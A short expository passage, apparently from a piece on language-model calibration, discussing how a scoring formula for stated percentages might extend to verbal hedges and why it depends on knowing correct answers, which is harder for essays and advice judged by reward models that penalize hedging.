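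These results are for percentages, and a model's use of "maybe" may not improve along with them. A grader could apply the same formula to hedges by assigning each one a percentage, much as faithful uncertainty tuning does with its fixed table. The formula also requires knowing which answers are right. That is easy to check for a mathematics problem with an answer key, but much harder for essays and advice, where developers often have to rely on the judges and reward models that penalize hedges.
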